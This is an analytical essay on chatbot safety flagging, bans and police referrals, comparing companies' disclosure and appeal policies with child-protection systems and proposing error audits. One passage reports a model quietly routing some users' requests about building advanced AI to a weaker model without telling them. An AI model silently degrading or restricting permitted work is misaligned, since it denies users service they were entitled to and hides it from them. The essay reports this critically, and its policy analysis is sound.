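Safety software often has no category for survivors of abuse. Egal and Taskin examined 174 categories in 17 published safety frameworks, including those of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The categories describe things a model should not write, harmful intentions a user might have, and in a few cases the user's own condition. None covers a user who reports that someone else is hurting them. If a woman describes how her husband choked her, a system built on these categories could class her message as violent content or ignore it, but it has no label for a report of abuse.

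Ignoring signs of abuse seems to be the more common mistake, at least with children. In August 2026, Egal and Taskin sent five invented messages, written as if by children, to six consumer chatbots. In one, the child asks for help with homework and mentions being hurt at home. No chatbot asked the open follow-up question that child interviewers recommend. The only message that all six recognized as harmful was one in which a child described a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret.

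Egal and Taskin warn against correcting this with a more sensitive detector. Children often complain that a parent yelled at them, so it would flag thousands of ordinary families and could report them to child protective services. Families who are already reported to hotlines too often would then be reported by a chatbot as well. This is the only place where the chatbot's errors could add directly to the hotline system's.

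Intrusive thoughts are a common symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder. A new mother may be tormented by images of stabbing her baby precisely because she would never want to do it. She has good reason not to tell a doctor, who is a mandated reporter, and may feel safer telling a chatbot. Her message would contain a victim and a method, two of the details that make a threat look credible. A reviewer who knows the disorder would recognize her horror at the thought. OpenAI's mental health experts advise on difficult cases, but they can only help if the first reviewer realizes the case is difficult.

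Psychosis is a harder case because a small number of people who write about enemies do go on to attack them, though most never do. If attacks were more common among people with psychosis, a system with equal precision across groups would again wrongly flag more of the harmless people in that group. A wrong flag would also harm them more, since a police visit could seem to confirm that enemies were after them. Nobody has measured how often any of this happens.

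### Marks that last

A chatbot ban, like the jail records in Allegheny's score, can outlast the events that led to it. OpenAI tries to spot banned users who open new accounts. It missed the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case, so O'Leary promised Canada's government a stronger system that would prioritize the highest-risk offenders.

This is a sensible response to dangerous users after a failure that may have cost lives, but it can also lead to a second mistake against a lawful user who was wrongly banned. A novelist whom OpenAI has wrongly banned will naturally open another account, which looks like an attempt to get around the rules. Suppose reviewers clear 99 percent of wrong flags on new users but only 95 percent of those on people with an earlier ban. A harmless person with an earlier ban is then five times as likely to be referred after a flag as a harmless new user, even if both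 wrote the same thing.

Anthropic similarly lists repeated violations of its usage policy as a reason to ban someone after an identity check. In business accounts, it normally deletes conversations with its strongest models after 30 days but can keep those under a safety investigation longer, so a flag can also leave a longer record to judge the user by.

The extra burden on people with an earlier wrong ban is inferred from these rules, and it may be smaller than in child protection. A parent cannot choose another county database, but a banned user may be able to switch companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to share lists of users they banned for violence. The Tumbler Ridge case also shows that a ban doesn't always follow the user.

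A flag on one user could spread to people who share a device or account, as when Google reportedly suspended a British family's accounts. A company that linked accounts by device could make the same mistake with roommates or families who share a computer, which poorer households are more likely to do. Beyond the reported Google case, it is unknown whether any AI company links accounts in a way that penalizes other members of a household.

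## Notice, appeal and published error rates

If an AI company bans a novelist over messages written for a book, the novelist finds out at the next login and can appeal. If the company instead reports the novelist to the police, who investigate and take no action, the novelist may never find out. In that case, the novelist can't explain the messages, and nobody corrects the reviewers' mistake.

A successful appeal fixes only one case. If reviewers wrongly ban people who write in a particular dialect twice as often as other users, each of those people sees only their own ban and can't tell there is a pattern. To find the pattern, somebody has to record each decision along with the user's group and compare the groups. Researchers could measure the racial gap at Michigan's child abuse hotline because the state had records of the calls its screeners dismissed, including the child's race.

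### What companies disclose about police referrals

In October 2026 Cheon and colleagues collected and read 27 public documents from six American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXSI), which makes the chatbot Grok. They wanted to know how much the documents tell users about when a company would report a conversation to the police without a police request.

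Cheon and colleagues judged the documents against eight criteria, based mostly on American rules about breaking a confidence to prevent harm: the medical privacy law HIPAA, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. A referral that fails a "required" criterion cannot be justified. A company may depart from a "presumptive" one only under a narrow exception it has published in advance. All three sets of rules require urgency in some form, but Cheon and colleagues made imminence presumptive. If it were required, a company could not report someone who had bought a weapon and scouted a location but not set a date.

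| Criterion | Strength | What the documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| The harm is about to happen | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| It is clear who or what is in danger | Presumptive | No company requires it |
| A person decides, using facts from the conversation, and the company has published which facts count | Required | Only OpenAI describes human review before a referral, and no company publishes the deciding facts |
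| Police hear about risks to others, not self-harm | Recommended | Only OpenAI limits police referrals this way |
| The company discloses what types of information it hands over and sends only what is necessary | Required | Only Microsoft names the types and says it limits the amount |
| The state needs separate permission to punish the user for the conversation itself | Recommended, for governments | Not assessed |
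| The company explains its procedure beforehand and tells the user once the danger has passed | Explanation required, later notice recommended | Only OpenAI explains both its procedure and its test, and no company promises later notice |

OpenAI does best by a wide margin, but that result depends on which of its documents prevails. Its safety notice from April limits referrals to imminent and credible risks to others, but its privacy policy, updated in September, lets it share data with governments to protect its own property or when it decides that a user has broken its terms. OpenAI doesn't say which document prevails. Cheon and colleagues followed the safety notice because it deals specifically with referrals. If the privacy policy prevails, none of the six companies limits its referrals to serious physical harm.

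Microsoft specifically mentions emergencies involving death or serious injury, but it may also report crimes against itself, its employees or its customers. Anthropic's documents cover serious harm to any person or to property and leave some reporting to the company's sole discretion. Meta lists emergencies, fraud prevention and protecting its own rights. Google and xAI mention only broad purposes, such as protecting safety and property, and don't name the police as a recipient.

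All six companies leave out the facts that decide a referral and say nothing about telling the user afterward. The second omission is odd, because five of the six have a policy of notifying users when a government requests their data. OpenAI (2026) promises to notify the user before handing over data in response to such a request, or later if the law forbids it at the time, with exceptions for emergencies. OpenAI therefore gives a firmer promise of notice to a user the police already suspect than to one only OpenAI suspected.

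The study's main limit is that it covers only companies' written policies. A company could notify every user it reports without having a policy about it, or publish a narrow rule and ignore it. The three evaluators were also study authors and worked from shared guidelines. All three agreed on 41 of 48 judgments, but they at first read the broad privacy provisions as setting the scope of referrals, and changed this reading only after adopting a rule about which document prevails. The criteria are also partly a moral choice. Someone who thinks a missed attack is far worse than a mistaken visit might reject the presumption that a referral needs an identifiable target.

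### What a banned user can do

A banned user is in a better position than one whom a company has quietly reported, though how much the user learns varies. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company "may notify" the user of its reasons and "may reassess" after an appeal. OpenAI also warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to further action, which might discourage someone it has already misjudged. Users can appeal through a link in OpenAI's email or by filling in a form. OpenAI's British help page, *UK Online Safety Act*, gives a target of 10 business days for most reviews. According to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, users can also contest warnings, which is worth doing because OpenAI considers past violations when choosing a penalty.

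Users banned by Anthropic log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. They can usually export their conversations too, but Anthropic may restrict this depending on the violation. A novelist might therefore lose the drafts showing that a violent scene was fiction, much as some students in Lawrence lost the photographs that would have cleared them.

A user banned by a larger technology company can lose more than the chatbot. When Google closes an entire Google account, the user gets an explanation at sign-in, but for some violations Google will consider no more than two appeals, according to its *Your account is disabled*. Microsoft says users should hear back in about 14 days. If a suspension becomes permanent, the user forfeits subscriptions and any account balance, according to Microsoft's *Account suspension*. The least protective terms are in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*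 (2026), which allow the company to close an account without notice if it decides that the person's use could cause harm, though the user can appeal by email.

In all these cases, the company that made the decision also judges the appeal. European law gives users a partial alternative. In a 2024 version of its appeals page, Microsoft told users in the European Union that they could take some disputes to a certified outside body, but its examples were its app store and a Minecraft marketplace, not its chatbot.

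Meta has gone further with its social networks, where an outside panel, the Oversight Board, reviews its moderation decisions. The board took its first case about a closed account after asking for the power to do so for years, board member Suzanne Nossel told the Baltimore television station WMAR (*Locked out of Instagram or Facebook*). The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and the case drew over 750 public comments (Oversight Board, 2026). The board agreed with the ban because the account contained severe threats of violence, but said that users should get detailed reasons and that Meta needed a penalty between ordinary strikes and permanent removal, such as a long suspension. In the board's article *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, a member describes constantly hearing from users who can't see why they lost their accounts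 and are desperate to reach a human. One case is limited evidence for judging the panel, and this one did not concern Meta's chatbot.

Anthropic changed its position on a milder measure in June 2026. When it released Claude Fable 5, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the model would silently pass some requests about building advanced AI to a weaker model. AI researchers objected. The next day Anthropic said users would see every such switch, and developers using the model through their own software would get a reason for each refusal. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

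Users learn from that notice that a request was flagged, but not whether the company now thinks they are dangerous, and most of the people it helped were building AI. Still, Anthropic made the change within days, which suggests that telling users about some flags is technically easy. The researchers could complain because they had read about the practice in the safety document, but someone whom a company has wrongly reported to the police has no such document to read.

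### What an accused parent can do

Parents accused of abuse or neglect have stronger rights, at least on paper. To receive certain federal grants, a state must have investigators tell parents at first contact what the allegation is and must let people appeal findings against them. It must also promptly remove unsubstantiated cases from records that the public can see or employers use for background checks, although child protective services (CPS) may keep them in its own files to assess future risk.

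After substantiating an allegation, the agency typically writes to the parent, who has a limited time to ask for a review or a hearing. At the hearing the agency has to defend its finding before an official who did not make it. A parent who wins can have the entry in the state's central registry removed or changed. Most states also provide poor parents with a lawyer when the agency asks a court to remove a child.

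Appeals uncovered many errors in New York's child abuse registry. In *Valmonte v. Bane* (1994), a federal appeals court heard the case of a mother whom the state had listed for slapping her 11-year-old daughter. Nearly three quarters of the people who asked New York to remove their names eventually succeeded. The court blamed the state's low standard of proof, "some credible evidence", and held that the procedure was unconstitutional. The success rate would probably have been lower if everyone on the list had asked, since people with strong cases had more reason to do so.

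By comparison, only about 3 percent of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded in late 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Anthropic's bans may be more accurate than New York's findings were, or a parent who can hear the evidence and answer it in person may have a better chance of exposing a mistake than a user filling in a form. Anthropic has not published anything that would distinguish these explanations.

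Without such a hearing, even proof of innocence may not be enough to undo a false accusation. California police arrested Craig and Wendy Humphries in 2001 after a daughter accused them of abuse. A criminal court declared the couple factually innocent and a juvenile court found the allegations untrue, but their names stayed in the state's child abuse index because California had no procedure to contest an entry. A federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that this violated their rights. Mark, the San Francisco father whose account Google closed, was in a similar position after the police cleared him.

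Good lawyers also seem to help. Gerber and colleagues (2019) compared New York City families whose lawyers shared an office with social workers and parent advocates to families whose lawyers worked alone. Over four years, children in the first group spent about four months less in foster care, and the researchers detected no increase in later maltreatment. Families were not randomly assigned to lawyers, so some of the difference may have other causes.

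These rights mostly begin with an investigation, so a family cannot use them if CPS screens out the hotline report. A family that CPS investigates and clears generally has no finding to appeal, even if the report stays on file. These cases most resemble a chatbot flag that a reviewer dismisses, and in both systems the people reported or flagged have almost no way to correct the record.

Child protection is furthest ahead in publishing statistics. The federal government publishes how many reports states screen in, what investigators find, and the race of the children they find to be victims. Researchers can also apply for records of individual cases. Decades of published data have not closed the racial gap, but they have allowed Drake's team and Baron's team to argue about how much of it is unwarranted. Nobody outside an AI company has the data to have that argument about chatbot flags.

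The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online services to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation, including its possible error rate. The act covers only some features of Claude.ai, according to the overview of Anthropic's report for May to December 2025. The overview describes how the company's classifiers work but gives no error rate for them. The figures are in separate templates.

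### Which errors each remedy would reveal

A company could show where wrong flags are caught by publishing how many accounts its software flagged, how many of those a person read, how many the reviewers cleared, and how many led to bans or police referrals. If reviewers cleared 99 percent, most of the software's flags were probably wrong. A 5 percent clearance rate could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers approve whatever it sends them, and the counts alone couldn't show which. Police findings would expose some intent errors, where a user typed a threat without meaning it, but police don't necessarily report back to the company.

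The company could estimate what share of its flags are rule errors, where the user broke no rule, by having new reviewers judge a random sample of 1,000 flagged accounts without knowing the original decisions. If they found that 300 had broken no rule, about 30 percent of all the company's flags would be rule errors, give or take three percentage points. Dividing the estimated number of wrong flags by the total number of users would also closely approximate the false positive rate, because nearly all users are harmless.

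Sampling unflagged accounts would be a poor way to find the dangerous people the software missed. In the invented example of 100 million users, the software misses 10 of the 100 people planning an attack, and a sample of 10,000 unflagged accounts would have about one chance in a thousand of including any of them. A company would learn more by working backward from known attacks, as OpenAI did when it found a second account after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

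The unflagged sample has a different use. To find out whether crime writers get more than their share of wrong flags, a company needs to know how many of its users write crime fiction, which it can only learn by looking at ordinary accounts too. But strangers would then read the private chats of people nobody suspected. Asking users for permission first would be fairer, although those who agree may not be typical.

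Small differences between groups also take a lot of data to detect. To have a good chance of distinguishing a 98 percent clearance rate from a 99 percent one, a company would need about 2,300 wrong flags from each group. A company with 100,000 wrong flags a year could collect that many for large groups, but probably not for small ones such as deaf users.

Outside auditors could find design faults that the staff who built the system may not think to look for. The ACLU's auditors retrained Allegheny County's risk score without the permanent mark for parents who had been in jail and found that it predicted almost as well. Auditors of an AI company could similarly test how its flags change if the software ignores earlier bans. They could also submit the same angry message in standard English and in African American English, which would show whether the software reacts to dialect and would need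 no information about real users. This test would not show whether some people get flagged more because they write more or because the company watches their accounts more closely. Audits also become outdated, as the ACLU's did, and AI companies update their software much faster than a county does.

Cheon and colleagues propose that companies tell users about a referral once the danger has passed. This would expose intent errors, since the user can supply facts that the chat lacks. A company could delay or omit the notice if it would obstruct an investigation or increase the risk, but would have to record why. Under HIPAA's weaker model, patients can ask for a list of certain disclosures of their records. Few chatbot users would think to ask for such a list.

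The case for notice is weaker when a reviewer has dismissed the flag, because telling 100,000 harmless people a year that a stranger had read their chats would frighten some of them into silence. Published counts and samples would expose those errors with less harm.

Another proposal would require a judge's approval before prosecutors could use a referred conversation to punish someone for the words themselves. Prosecutors could still use it as evidence of other crimes. The judge might ask whether the company had good grounds for the referral and whether the user had done anything outside the conversation, such as buying a weapon. In the Florida case of the man who threatened his former girlfriend, the texts he had sent her would have counted as such an act. The woman in Lee County faces a charge over the messages alone, so a judge could catch a mistake about her intent, though only after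 deputies had arrested her.

Cheon and colleagues also want companies to send the police only the relevant excerpts and the details needed to identify the person. This protects privacy, but it could make mistakes about intent harder to spot, because the excerpts may leave out conversation that would help the user. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer has already complained about missing context.

Expert review would catch errors about intent that ordinary reviewers miss, such as mistaking a mother's intrusive thoughts for a plan. OpenAI already consults mental health experts on difficult cases. Sending them a random sample of the cases that reviewers thought were easy would show how many errors the experts never see. But experts predict violence poorly, so their disagreement with a reviewer would be a reason to look again rather than proof of a mistake.

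### Objections

Telling a user that a company has reported him could lead a real attacker to destroy evidence or act sooner. But companies already give much of this warning when they ban someone. OpenAI writes that its bans for violence make clear to users that "they have crossed a line", and the Tumbler Ridge attacker knew that she had lost her account. Notice sent after the police had had time to respond would add that they were involved, which most people whom officers visited or arrested would already know. It would matter most to people whom the police checked but never contacted, and who may still have a file. The hard part is deciding when the danger has passed, because the company rarely knows and the police may have little reason to say.

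Publishing criteria could help people evade them. If a company reported only threats that name a victim, a weapon and a date, someone planning an attack could leave out the date. Cheon and colleagues would publish the facts that decide a referral but keep the detection software secret, and would allow exceptions for concrete preparations. Some people planning attacks would still learn something useful. But vague rules may silence people who need help. The evidence for this is indirect. Views of Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in 2013. The risk of evasion hardly applies to error rates, because knowing that 30 percent of flags were wrong would not help anyone plan an attack.

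Companies may also say that they can't check for disparities because they don't know which users are Black or disabled. They could estimate these traits, and Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI is already working on restrictions for users it predicts are under 18. But guesses about race based on names or writing style would be wrong for many people, and Michigan's experience suggests that such errors hide part of a real gap. Guessing disability from private conversations would itself be a serious intrusion.

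Users could choose to state their own race or disability instead. Suppose 50,000 did so, a tenth of them from one group, and the software wrongly flags 0.3 percent of that group's harmless members and 0.078 percent of other harmless users. About 15 people in the group and 35 others would be wrongly flagged, enough to reveal the nearly fourfold gap in rates. A 30 percent gap would be too small to distinguish from chance. Inviting people who have already been flagged would give more data, but they would first have to learn about the flag. People who fear the company would be the least likely to volunteer, and they may include many of those it has wrongly flagged.
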